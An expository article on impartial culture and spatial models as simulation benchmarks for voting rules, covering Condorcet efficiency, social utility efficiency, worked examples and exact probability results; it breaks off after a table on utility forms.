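# Impartial culture and spatial models as benchmarks for comparing voting rules by simulation

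## The two kinds of simulated electorate and how voting rules are scored on them

A voting rule is a procedure that turns ballots into a winner. Under plurality, the most familiar rule, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, have devised many others, and different rules can pick different winners from the same voters. Researchers often compare rules by simulation. They generate thousands of artificial elections, apply every rule to each one, and count how often each rule picks a good winner.

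Simulations that compare voting rules commonly use one of two benchmarks to generate voters' preferences. Under impartial culture, each voter draws a ranking of the candidates at random, with every ranking equally likely. Under a spatial model, voters and candidates are points in a space of opinions, and each voter prefers nearer candidates. The choice of benchmark can change how voting rules rank against each other.

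### Eight rules on one electorate

In a simple spatial model, 100 voters have positions on a line that runs from left to right, with 41 at 0, 20 at 3 and 39 at 10. There are three candidates, A at 0, B at 3 and C at 5. Each voter ranks them from nearest to farthest.

| Voters | Position | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | A>B>C |
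| 20 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | B>C>A |
| 39 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 5 | C>B>A |

An election's profile is the full list of its voters' rankings. Plurality counts only each voter's first choice. A has 41 first places, C has 39 and B has 20, so A wins, although the other 59 voters all put A last. A would therefore lose a two-way contest against either rival, 59 to 41. Theorists call a candidate who loses every two-way contest a Condorcet loser.

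A two-round runoff sends the top two candidates to a second vote unless somebody already has a majority. Here A meets C, the 20 voters who liked B best prefer C, and C wins by 59 to 41. Instant runoff voting (IRV), also called the Hare rule and in the United States usually ranked-choice voting, needs only one set of ranked ballots. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each, and repeats until somebody has a majority. Here it also eliminates B and elects C. With three candidates, the two procedures always elect the same one if voters keep to their rankings. With four, they can elect different candidates, as in a 19-voter example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

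Coombs's rule also eliminates candidates one at a time, but it removes whoever has the most last places. A has 59 of them and is eliminated first. The 41 ballots that ranked A first pass to B, who beats C by 61 to 39.

With m candidates, the Borda count gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second place, and so on down to zero for last place. B wins with 41 + 40 + 39 = 120 points, while C collects 98 and A collects 82.

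B also beats each rival one against one, A by 59 to 41 and C by 61 to 39, which makes B the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet method is any rule that elects such a candidate whenever one exists, so they all elect B here. They differ only when there is no Condorcet winner, which can happen because majorities can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Black's procedure then uses the Borda count, for instance, and Copeland's rule picks the candidate with the best record of two-way wins. IRV eliminated B at the first count. Researchers call this a centre squeeze, in which a central candidate who would beat each rival one against one is eliminated early because too few voters rank them first.

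Approval voting and score voting need more than a ranking. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Under score voting, each voter rates every candidate on a fixed scale, and the highest average wins. The ranking A>B>C doesn't show whether the voter would approve of B, so a simulation needs a rule for how voters fill in their ballots. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, assumed that a voter assigns each candidate a utility, a number for how much she values that candidate's election, and approves every candidate whose utility is at least her average. If utility is minus the distance, the voters at 0 have utilities of 0, −3 and −5, averaging −2.67, so they approve A alone. The voters at 3 approve B alone, and those at 10 approve both B and C. B wins with 59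 approvals to A's 41 and C's 39. Score voting also elects B if each voter gives her favourite 1, her least favourite 0 and the middle candidate a proportional rating in between. A different formula for utility would change both sets of ballots.

### Why researchers simulate elections

Different voting rules can pick three defensible winners from one electorate, and we can't decide which rule to trust by looking for one without faults, because every rule has some. Plurality elected a Condorcet loser in the example above, and the Borda count can pass over a Condorcet winner. In Condorcet's own example of 81 voters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, yet B has 109 Borda points to A's 101.

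Under IRV, a candidate can lose by gaining support. Suppose 6 voters rank A>B>C, 5 rank C>A>B, 4 rank B>C>A and 2 rank B>A>C. C is eliminated first, and A beats B by 11 to 6. Now suppose the last two voters switch to A>B>C. B has only 4 first places and is eliminated instead, those 4 ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8. Coombs's rule has the same fault. Condorcet methods have a different fault. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, every such method sometimes gives a group of voters a better result if they don't vote.

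A list of the criteria a voting rule violates is useful, but Green-Armytage and his co-authors point out that it does not show how often each failure would occur in practice or how much weight one failure deserves against another. A rule that fails a criterion once in ten thousand elections may be a better choice than one that fails the same criterion in one election out of ten.

Records of real elections hold too little information to count how often voting rules fail. A plurality ballot names only one candidate. Ranked ballots hold more, but voters often leave them incomplete. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) puts the typical share of American ranked-choice voters who rank only one candidate at about 35%. No ballot records utilities, so two voters who both write A>B>C may differ greatly in how much they would mind B winning. Either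 may also have voted tactically.

In a simulation the researcher knows every voter's ranking and utilities because the program generated them. Green-Armytage and colleagues argue that using such voters is legitimate because the aim is to judge rules, not the outcome of any particular election. They caution that a rule's success depends on the process that generates the voters, so researchers should try several processes and look for results that persist. They also caution that sincere voting is an assumption, which is less believable for rules that often reward insincerity.

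### Impartial culture and its relatives

Laslier (2010), in *In Silico Voting Experiments*, uses the word "culture" for any random procedure that generates a profile of preferences. Impartial culture (IC) is the simplest. With m candidates there are m! possible rankings, which means 6 for three candidates and 120 for five. The program gives each voter one of these rankings at random, with equal probability and independently of the other voters, then applies the voting rules to the ballots. The idea goes back to Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, who used it in 1952 to study how often majority preferences form a cycle.

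Impartial anonymous culture (IAC) instead makes every possible tally of voters per ranking equally likely. For three candidates and V voters, a tally is a list of six whole numbers that add up to V, and with 99 voters there are about 92 million such lists. A program can sample from them without listing them all by simulating an urn that starts with one ball for each ranking. For each voter, the program draws a ball at random, assigns the voter that ranking, and returns the ball together with one more of the same kind.

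Under IC, two voters choosing between candidates A and B both choose A with probability 1/4, both choose B with probability 1/4, and split with probability 1/2. In the urn model, two of the three balls at the second draw match the first ball drawn, so the second voter makes the same choice as the first with probability 2/3. The three outcomes then each have probability 1/3, as IAC requires.

IC and IAC differ sharply in large electorates. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, each candidate under IC almost always gets within about one percentage point of a third of the first places, and the chance that anyone has a majority shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Under IAC, some candidate has a majority of first places in about 9 elections out of 16. With many candidates, though, the two models are similar. Eight candidates can be ranked in 40,320 ways, so the IAC urn starts with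 40,320 balls and hardly changes when a hundred voters add one ball each.

IC and IAC produce only rankings, whereas the random society also gives each voter a numerical utility for each candidate. In *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978), Robert Weber drew each of these utilities independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A simulation program fills a table with one row per voter and one column per candidate, then sorts each row to get that voter's ranking. Since the columns are interchangeable, every ranking is equally likely, and the rankings alone follow impartial culture. Each column total measures how much the electorate as a whole values that candidate.

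Researchers have other ways to attach utilities. For their version of IC, Green-Armytage and his co-authors drew the utilities from a normal distribution. For IAC, they first drew each voter's ranking from the urn, then drew three utilities from a normal distribution and assigned them to the candidates to match the ranking.

### The spatial model

In a spatial model, voters' preferences depend on their distance from the candidates. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions, a distribution for the voters and one for the candidates. One dimension might stand for left and right, and a second might separate economic from cultural questions. The program draws a point for each voter, called the voter's ideal point, and a point for each candidate. It ranks the candidates on each voter's ballot from nearest to farthest in straight-line distance. If the study calls for utilities, the program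 calculates them from the distances with a formula.

Researchers set up spatial models differently. Laslier scattered voters and candidates evenly over an interval or a box. Green-Armytage and his co-authors used a normal distribution for both, with 99 voters, and generated 30,000 elections in one dimension and another 30,000 in eight. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, also used normal distributions, but varied the number of dimensions, the correlation between them and the candidate dispersion (how widely candidates spread relative to voters).

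McCune and Wilson modelled a polarised electorate, one whose voters cluster in separate camps, by drawing the positions of 4,001 voters and three candidates from a mixture of two normal distributions centred on −1 and 1. A smaller standard deviation for each distribution makes the electorate more polarised. At 0.25 almost no voters fall between the camps, while at 0.70 the camps overlap. Another version puts 60% of the voters in the left camp and 40% in the right.

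In one dimension, a Condorcet winner always exists. It is the candidate nearest to the median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right. In the electorate of 100, the median voter is at 3, the same position as B. With two or more dimensions, majorities can again form a cycle, and there may be no Condorcet winner.

### What each benchmark is good for

The case for impartial culture starts from its symmetry. No candidate has an advantage before the rankings are drawn, and, as Laslier notes, one cannot infer anything about how some voters rank the candidates from how others rank them. If a rule does badly in such an electorate, the cause cannot be a bias towards moderates or extremists that the researcher built in.

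Impartial culture has no settings beyond the numbers of voters and candidates. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, surveyed the election experiments at three large artificial intelligence conferences between 2010 and 2023. Among papers with ranked ballots, 54.6% used impartial culture and 20% used spatial models. They attribute impartial culture's popularity to its simplicity, because every experiment that uses it draws from the same distribution and researchers can compare results across papers. They accept it as a common yardstick but call it "highly unrealistic", and they were worried that 16.2% of the papers relied on it alone.

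Impartial culture and IAC are also simple enough that theorists can often calculate probabilities without simulation. McCune and Wilson asked how often IRV elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score when there are three candidates and a very large electorate. Under IAC the probability is exactly 4301/241920, or about 1.78%. Under impartial culture it is about 2.81%, which they calculated using a geometric argument and numerical integration. They had no such method for their spatial models, so they had to run simulations.

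IC is very unrealistic, because it produces contests in which all the candidates finish almost level. McCune and Wilson regard it as something like a worst case, since near-ties make strange outcomes relatively likely. This is a fair defence for failures caused by close contests, where a small failure rate under IC is reassuring. It is weaker for failures caused by how voters' opinions are distributed. In some of McCune and Wilson's polarised spatial models, IRV elected the candidate with the lowest total utility more than 20% of the time. IC cannot represent that polarisation because it gives voters and candidates no positions.

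Spatial models represent the structure of voters' opinions. Voters with nearby ideal points cast similar ballots, so opinions form blocs, as they do in politics. Candidates can be moderate or extreme, a distinction that has no meaning under impartial culture. A researcher can also move voters further apart or a candidate closer to the centre and see how each rule's results change. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, describes the model as a common framework for theories of legislative and electoral voting that empirical researchers increasingly use too.

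The modeller must choose the dimensions, the distributions and the candidate dispersion, and each choice is open to question and can change the result. The one-dimensional version also makes an assumption that is hard to defend for elections between people. If A, B and C stand in that order from left to right, no voter can rank B last, so two of the six rankings never occur. With more candidates, only the two at the ends can come last. Green-Armytage and his co-authors find this reasonable for a question such as how much to spend on a project, but plainly inconsistent with how voters rank candidates for office. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), which also uses spatial models, concedes that real preferences "may not even be approximately single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked when the candidates have an agreed order along a line and each voter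 likes candidates less as they get further from her favourite in either direction.

### Two ways to score a rule

With a stock of artificial elections to hand, the researcher needs a definition of a good winner. One candidate for the title is the Condorcet winner, and it leads to this measure:

Condorcet efficiency = (number of elections in which the rule elects the Condorcet winner) ÷ (number of elections that have a Condorcet winner)

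Suppose a program generates 1,000 elections, 900 of them have a Condorcet winner, and a rule elects that candidate in 810 of those. The rule's Condorcet efficiency is 90%. The calculation excludes the other 100 elections, so it doesn't measure how well a rule performs when majority preferences form a cycle. Condorcet methods score 100% by definition.

The alternative is to add up utilities. The candidate with the highest sum is the utilitarian winner. A researcher can simply count how often a rule elects that candidate, as Green-Armytage and colleagues did, but such a count treats a near miss like a disaster. Social utility efficiency measures how much a rule's mistakes cost:

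Social utility efficiency = (mean utility of the elected candidate − mean utility of a random candidate) ÷ (mean utility of the best candidate − mean utility of a random candidate)

The researcher averages each of these quantities over all the elections in the run and then divides. A rule that always elects the utilitarian winner scores 100%, one that does only as well as choosing a candidate at random scores zero, and one that does worse scores below zero.

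Weber introduced the measure as "effectiveness", defined as the limit for very large random societies. Merrill called it social utility efficiency when he scored seven rules on random societies and spatial models. In a random society of 25 voters, a random candidate has an expected total utility of 12.5, since each voter contributes one half on average. With three candidates, Weber's approximation for the best of them is about 13.72. The table that endolith transcribed in *Some quotes from Weber (1978)* gives 13.43 for the plurality winner and 13.56 for the Borda winner. Plurality therefore achieves 0.93 of the possible 1.22 gain over a random candidate, or 76%, and the Borda count achieves 1.06, or 87%.

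If 12.5 were not subtracted, plurality would score 13.43 ÷ 13.72, or 98%, and every rule would seem to perform well, because even a random candidate would score 91%.

The Condorcet winner depends only on voters' rankings, and in a spatial model any formula that makes utility fall with distance gives the same rankings. The choice of formula therefore affects Condorcet efficiency only when the rule being tested is approval or score voting, whose ballots depend on utilities. Social utility efficiency always requires numerical utilities. In a random society these are generated directly, but in a spatial model the researcher must choose a formula to convert distances into utilities. For a distance d, linear utility is −d, quadratic utility is −d², and Gaussian utility is exp(−d²/2σ²), where the width σ sets how quickly a voter stops caring about differences between distant candidates. In the example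 of 41, 20 and 39 voters on a line, B is the Condorcet winner under all three formulas, but the utilitarian winner is B under linear utility, C under quadratic utility and A under a narrow enough Gaussian.

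## What can be proved about impartial culture

The oldest exact result about impartial culture is the chance that an electorate has a Condorcet winner at all.

### The chance of a Condorcet winner

Suppose a large, odd number of voters rank candidates A, B and C at random. Each voter gets a code of +1 if she prefers A to B and −1 if she prefers B to A, and a second code, defined the same way, for A against C. The first codes sum to A's margin over B, the number of votes by which A leads in that two-way contest, and the second codes sum to A's margin over C. A is the Condorcet winner when both margins are positive.

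A's margins over its two rivals are correlated because a voter who ranks A first helps A against both. Each margin is positive with probability 1/2, so if the two were independent, both would be positive a quarter of the time, and a Condorcet winner would exist in 75% of three-candidate elections. A voter's code for each rival is +1 if the voter ranks A above that rival and −1 otherwise. Of the six possible rankings, two put A first and make both codes +1, two put A last and make both −1, and two put A in the middle and give the codes opposite signs. The product of the codes is therefore +1 in four rankings and −1 in two, an average of 1/3. Since each code has mean 0 and variance 1, that average is also their correlation.

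By the central limit theorem, the two margins in a large electorate follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation. Two such variables with correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. The formula comes from geometry. If one rescales the axes until the cloud of possible outcomes is round, the outcomes with both margins positive fill a wedge, and the probability is the wedge's share of the full circle. For ρ = 1/3 the wedge is about 109.5 degrees wide, or 30.4% of the circle. Any of the three candidates may be the winner, so:

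Probability of a Condorcet winner = 3 × [1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π] ≈ 91.2%

In the other 8.8% of elections, majorities form a cycle. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, credits the figure to Guilbaud's 1952 work and tabulates the probability of a Condorcet winner for small electorates, which is already close to the limit at 94.4% with three voters and 92.2% with nine. Even-numbered electorates have fewer Condorcet winners because a pair of candidates can tie exactly. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, worked out how fast the probability converges and found that the main correction, of order 1/√n for n voters, depends only on whether n is odd or even.

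Under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), the probability that a Condorcet winner exists among three candidates approaches 15/16, or 93.75%, as the number of voters grows. Under both IAC and impartial culture, the probability falls as candidates are added, because a Condorcet winner must beat every other candidate.

| Candidates | Impartial culture | IAC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 83.8% |
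| 5 | 74.9% | 75.3% |

Bruns and Ichim (2021), in *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, computed the five-candidate IAC value as the volume of a 119-dimensional solid. The impartial-culture figure is 51.1% with ten candidates, and Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari (2005), in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, give a short proof that this figure tends to zero as the number of candidates grows.

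A Condorcet winner is even less likely when a small group chooses among many options. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, uses the example of friends choosing a holiday rental from a list. For three friends and m listings, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is about 2.78/√m, which is under 3% for 10,000 listings. For five friends, it falls faster, in proportion to m to the power −2/3.

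### Near-ties

Each voter adds +1 or −1 to a margin at random, so with n voters the margin has mean zero and standard deviation √n. With 100 voters, a typical margin is about 10 votes, or 10% of the electorate. With a million voters, it is about 1,000 votes, or 0.1%, a result of roughly 50.05% to 49.95%. At that size, a 1% margin would be ten standard deviations from the mean and practically never occur.

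A slight favourite changes this. Suppose each voter prefers A to B with probability 50.5% instead of 50%. Among 100 voters, A's expected lead is one vote, which is small compared with random swings of about ten. Among a million voters, the expected lead is 10,000 votes against swings of about 1,000, so A is practically certain to win. Impartial culture is the special case with no such lean, however many voters take part.

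This matters for comparing voting rules, because under impartial culture every rule responds to random swings. Plurality responds to swings in first-place votes, and a Condorcet method responds to swings in two-way contests. As the electorate grows, the percentage of elections in which the two elect the same winner converges to a fixed value below 100%.

In the Mallows model, voters' rankings scatter around one reference ranking and become less likely the further they are from it. Caizergues and colleagues note that, as the electorate grows, the probability that the top candidate in the reference ranking is the Condorcet winner tends to 1. The probability that plurality and the Borda count elect that candidate also tends to 1, so both rules would score perfectly in a simulation with many voters. Impartial culture does separate the rules, but only because its electorates have no real favourite.

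In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman point out that if the voters are a random sample from some population, Condorcet efficiency compares two statistics of the same sample. It is the probability that the rule's winner is the sample's Condorcet winner, given that one exists. They ask instead how often a rule applied to the sample matches the majority preferences of the population. Under impartial culture that question has no answer, because every pair of candidates is tied in the population.

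Near-ties also inflate the failure rates of voting rules. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Finding the Fairest Voting System Using Likelihood Analysis*, tested ten rules on 10,000 random profiles per setting. One criterion was independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the collective order of two candidates depend only on how voters rank those two. With three candidates and 1,000 voters, they found that the Borda count violated this criterion in 100% of profiles under impartial culture and in about 84% under IAC.

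A voter who prefers A to B gives A either one or two Borda points more than B, depending on where she ranks C. Changing C's position on the ballots can therefore reverse the Borda order of A and B unless one of them has at least a two-thirds majority over the other. This accounts for the difference, because a large electorate almost never produces such a majority under impartial culture but often does under IAC.

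### Where impartial culture is the worst case for cycles

A culture is a fixed list of probabilities, one for each ranking of the candidates, from which every voter draws independently. The rankings may contain ties. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) proved that, for three candidates and very large electorates, no culture makes majority cycles more likely than impartial culture does, provided that the culture's own majority preferences are not cyclic.

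Suppose that under some culture voters are more likely to prefer A to B than B to A. A large electorate will then almost certainly have a majority for A over B. If the culture's majority preferences are consistent, one unequal pair implies a second, and together the two rule out both possible cycles. So under a culture with consistent majority preferences, cycles can persist in large electorates only if every pair of candidates is exactly balanced.

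The second step compares these balanced cultures with one another. If ρA is the correlation between A's two margins, and ρB and ρC are the same for the other candidates, then:

Probability of a cycle = 1/4 − [arcsin(ρA) + arcsin(ρB) + arcsin(ρC)]/2π

If ballots have no ties, each one contributes a product of +1 for its top candidate, +1 for its bottom candidate and −1 for the middle one, so the three correlations add up to 1. The arcsine curve bends upwards for positive values, so the sum of the arcsines is smallest when all three correlations equal 1/3. These are the correlations under impartial culture, for which the formula gives 8.8%. Ties can only lower this figure, except that voters who are indifferent among all three candidates don't affect it.

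Almost any departure from impartial culture lowers the frequency of cycles, so a drop in cycles is poor evidence that a new assumption resembles actual voters. Tsetlin and his co-authors used the theorem to make this point about a 1995 result from Jones and colleagues, who had reported that letting voters rank candidates as equal cut the frequency of cycles from 8.8% to 5.6% in simulated electorates of 1,000,001. Jones and colleagues presented the drop as a gain in realism, since observers rarely find cycles in practice.

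The theorem holds only in the limit of an infinite electorate. For any fixed size, some cultures produce cycles more often than impartial culture does. Suppose 50.2% of a population rank A>B>C, 24.9% rank C>A>B and 24.9% rank B>C>A. A beats B and B beats C by about three to one, while A beats C by only 50.2% to 49.8%. In a random sample of 10,000 voters, A's expected margin over C is 40 votes with a standard deviation of 100, so C beats A about 34% of the time, creating a cycle. With a million voters, the expected margin is 4,000 votes with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the chance falls to about 3 in 100,000.

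The exclusion of cyclic cultures also matters. Suppose a third of the population ranks A>B>C, a third B>C>A and a third C>A>B. This culture treats the candidates symmetrically, but a random voter prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 2/3 each, so large electorates almost always have a cycle. Sauermann proved that rotating cultures of this kind give the lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner for any number of candidates and any odd number of voters. For three candidates and five voters the minimum is 63.0%, against 93.1% under impartial culture. Her result refutes William Gehrlein's earlier claim that cycles are most likely when voters are equally likely to prefer either candidate in every pair.

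Tsetlin and colleagues regard a culture with a built-in cycle as a degenerate case that assumes the paradox from the start. That is reasonable for a single culture, but such cultures are not vanishingly rare. In a large electorate, IAC amounts to drawing the population shares of the six rankings at random, and 1/16 of the possible draws contain a cycle. Nearly all of IAC's cycles come from these populations rather than from near-ties.

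The theorem is only a conjecture for more than three candidates. The original paper supports it with symmetry arguments and treats a rigorous proof as out of reach.

### How often plurality and Borda elect the Condorcet winner

In 1978, Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn calculated the limiting Condorcet efficiencies under impartial culture. For three candidates and a very large electorate, plurality elects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, 75.7% of the time, and the Borda count does so 90.1%.

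The Borda figure follows from the same geometry. A candidate's Borda score is the total number of votes she receives across her two-way contests, so the three margins between the candidates determine the Borda winner. After rescaling, the outcomes in which A is the Condorcet winner take up 30.4% of directions in the three-dimensional space of margins. Those in which A is also the Borda winner take up 27.4%, and the ratio of the two is 90.1%. The same method doesn't work for plurality, because the margins don't determine how many first places each candidate receives.

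The table shows these limits beside the IAC figures. Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley studied Condorcet efficiency under IAC at length. The three-candidate values are exact fractions: 119/135 for plurality, 41/45 for Borda and 17/27 for antiplurality, the rule that elects the candidate with the fewest last places. *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice* (2011) also finds the plurality value. The five-candidate column comes from Bruns and Ichim.

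| Rule | Impartial culture, 3 candidates | IAC, 3 candidates | IAC, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 75.7% | 88.1% | 61.4% |
| Borda count | 90.1% | 91.1% | 85.4% |
| Antiplurality | 75.7% | 63.0% | 50.9% |

Plurality's Condorcet efficiency is more than 12 percentage points higher under IAC than under impartial culture. The difference arises because one candidate has a majority of first places in about 9 of 16 IAC elections, but hardly ever in a large impartial-culture election, and a candidate with such a majority is always both the Condorcet winner and the plurality winner.

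Once elections become decisive, antiplurality loses about as much as plurality gains, because it ignores first places and so often fails to elect a majority favourite. The two rules tie under impartial culture because its elections are near-ties, in which any pattern of random swings is exactly as likely as its mirror image. A rule that uses only last places therefore does as well as one that uses only first places.

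With three candidates, Borda has the highest Condorcet efficiency under impartial culture among rules that award a fixed number of points for each position. Under IAC, the best such rule gives about 0.37 of a point for second place, instead of Borda's half, when first place is worth one. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts its efficiency at 92.5%, about 1.5 percentage points above Borda's. The same paper finds that plurality elects a Condorcet loser in exactly 1 in 36 three-candidate elections under IAC, while Borda never elects one. With five candidates, Bruns and Ichim put plurality's rate at 1.8%.

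They also calculated that, in five-candidate IAC elections, a second round between the top two candidates raises plurality's Condorcet efficiency from 61.4% to 83.2% and Borda's from 85.4% to 99.1%.

With five candidates, the two models nearly agree. *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections* (Vandercruyssen, 1999) reproduces Merrill's impartial-culture results for 25 voters, 62.1% for plurality and 86.2% for Borda. Both are within one percentage point of the IAC limits.

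### Weber's formulas for social utility efficiency

Weber's results for very large random societies, where utilities are independent and uniform, depend only on the correlation between the points a voter gives a candidate and her utility for that candidate.

A candidate's total points and total utility are both sums over many independent voters, so in a large electorate they follow a joint normal distribution. Electing the candidate with the most points then captures a fraction of the available utility proportional to the correlation between points and utility. With perfect correlation, the rule would always elect the utilitarian winner, and with no correlation it would do no better than a random choice.

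One correction is necessary. Under plurality and Borda each voter hands out a fixed total of points, so a point for one candidate is a point that the others don't get. This spreads the candidates' scores further apart, relative to the variation in any one score, than independent scores would be. With m candidates the spread grows by a factor of √(m/(m − 1)), which gives:

Social utility efficiency = (correlation of points with utility) × √(m/(m − 1))

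Under plurality, a voter gives one point to her favourite. The highest of m uniform draws averages m/(m + 1), against 1/2 for a typical candidate, and each candidate is the favourite with probability 1/m. The covariance of points with utility is therefore (1/m) × (m/(m + 1) − 1/2), which simplifies to (m − 1)/(2m(m + 1)). The points have standard deviation √(m − 1)/m, and a uniform draw has standard deviation 1/√12. Dividing the covariance by both gives a correlation of √(3(m − 1))/(m + 1), and the correction turns this into:

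Plurality: √(3m)/(m + 1)

Under the Borda count, a candidate's points are the number of rivals ranked below her. For any one rival, the covariance between beating that rival and the candidate's own utility is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, so for all m − 1 rivals it is (m − 1)/12. The points take each value from 0 to m − 1 equally often and have variance (m² − 1)/12. The correlation works out to √((m − 1)/(m + 1)), and after the correction:

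Borda: √(m/(m + 1))

For three candidates, plurality scores (√9)/4 = 75% and Borda √(3/4) = 86.6%. Weber's figures for 25 voters, quoted in the previous section, were already within about one percentage point of these limits.

| Candidates | Plurality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 95.3% |

With two candidates, plurality and Borda are both simple majority voting, and the missing 18.4% is lost because ballots don't record strength of preference. As candidates are added, a plurality ballot records a smaller share of the voter's preferences, and plurality's score falls towards zero. A Borda ballot becomes more informative. For example, if a voter ranks one candidate 30th out of 100, her utility for that candidate is almost certainly close to 0.7.

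The Borda count does so well here because its points are spaced like voters' average utilities for the candidates at each rank. With three candidates and utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a voter's first, second and third choices have average utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The averages are evenly spaced for any number of candidates, as Borda points are. Adding up Borda points is therefore equivalent to adding up the best estimates of each voter's utilities from her ranking. Other voters' ballots cannot improve these estimates, because all the utilities are independent. So in a random society, no rule that uses only rankings can have a higher social utility efficiency than the Borda count. Weber concluded that with many candidates Borda is essentially as effective as any voting system can be.

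Borda's optimality depends on the uniform distribution. If utilities instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, each voter finds most candidates nearly worthless and a few very valuable. With three candidates, a voter's first, second and third choices then have average utilities of 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. The gap between first and second is twice the gap between second and third, so the best points are 1, 1/3 and 0. If utilities follow a normal distribution, Borda remains the best ranking rule for three candidates, but for five the best points have a wider gap between first and second place than between second and third.

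A rule whose ballots carry information that a ranking lacks can do better with few candidates. Suppose each voter approves every candidate whose utility for her is above 1/2. Approvals for different candidates are then independent, so no correction applies. The correlation between approval and utility is √3/2, so approval voting scores 86.6% whatever the number of candidates. This is higher than majority vote's score with two candidates, equal to Borda's with three, and lower than Borda's with four or more.

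All these percentages are shares of the utility gained by electing the best candidate instead of a random one, so they hide how small that gain is when the electorate is indifferent. With three candidates and a million voters, a random candidate has a total utility of about 500,000 and the best candidate has about 244 more. The difference between plurality's 75% and Borda's 86.6% is therefore about 28 units out of 500,000.

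### Is it a neutral worst case?

Critics of impartial culture object that nobody votes at random. Its defenders reply with the two claims introduced earlier, that the model favours no candidate and that it is something like a worst case. If both claims hold, a rule that performs acceptably under the model should perform at least as well in practice.

Impartial culture is neutral between candidates, but so are other models. In *The Impartial, Anonymous, and Neutral Culture Model*, Eğecioğlu and Giritligil extend IAC, which disregards voters' names, to a model that also disregards candidates' names. They warn that randomly sampling profiles can create a bias for or against some rules.

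A model that treats the candidates identically can still favor some voting rules over others. Impartial culture and IAC both treat them identically, but in the efficiencies above, Borda's lead over plurality with three candidates is 14 points under impartial culture and 3 points under IAC. The random society also favors Borda, because its uniform distribution makes Borda's evenly spaced points exactly the right ones.

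The claim that impartial culture is a worst case holds up better, but only for cycles. With three candidates and a very large electorate, the probability of a cycle is at most 8.8% under any culture without a built-in cycle, and real elections with many voters seldom lack a Condorcet winner. The theorem doesn't cover how well a rule performs when a Condorcet winner exists, and impartial culture is not the worst case there.

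The electorate of 100 voters from the previous section gives a counterexample when converted into a culture in which each voter independently ranks A>B>C with probability 41%, B>C>A with probability 20% and C>B>A with probability 39%. B beats both A and C, and C beats A, all by wide margins, so the conditions of the theorem hold and the probability of a cycle tends to zero as the electorate grows. Yet in large electorates plurality almost always elects A and IRV almost always elects C, so the Condorcet efficiency of both rules also tends to zero.

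Simulations produce the same reversal without a hand-picked electorate. Accurate Democracy, a website about voting methods, reproduces results that Chamberlin and Cohen published in 1978 for four candidates and 1,000 voters. Under impartial culture, IRV elected the Condorcet winner 92% of the time and the Borda count 89%. In a four-dimensional spatial model with low candidate dispersion, the figures were 32% for IRV and 85% for Borda.

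## Linear, quadratic and Gaussian utility, and which candidate each counts as best

For the 100 voters at 0, 3 and 10, each utility form gives a different utilitarian winner because utility falls with distance at a different rate in each.

### What the utility form leaves alone

All three forms give a sincere voter the same ranking, so the winners under plurality, IRV, the Borda count and every Condorcet method don't depend on the formula. Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2018) point out in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* that a procedure that uses only rankings cannot respond to changes in utilities that preserve their order, so without further assumptions it cannot identify the option with the highest total utility.

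Voters' rankings stay the same across the three utility functions only if distance is measured the same way. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, combined linear utility with city-block distance, which adds up the gaps on each dimension, and used straight-line distance for quadratic and Gaussian utility. A voter at (0, 0) prefers a candidate at (2, 2) to one at (3, 0) by straight-line distance (2.83 against 3), but prefers the one at (3, 0) by city-block distance (3 against 4). Heitzig and Simmons also tried models in which each candidate has its own width, representing a narrow or broad platform. If a narrow and a broad candidate are close together, voters near them prefer the narrow one and voters far away prefer the broad one.

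Approval and score ballots do change with the utility form. The table uses the ballot rules from the earlier example, in which a voter approves every candidate whose utility is at least her average and scores the candidates from 0 to 1.

| Votes for A, B, C | Linear | Quadratic | Gaussian, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 41, **59**, 39 | 41, **100**, 59 | **41**, 20, 39 |
| Score voting | 41.0, **59.8**, 45.7 | 41.0, **72.8**, 50.1 | 41.0, 20.5, **41.5** |

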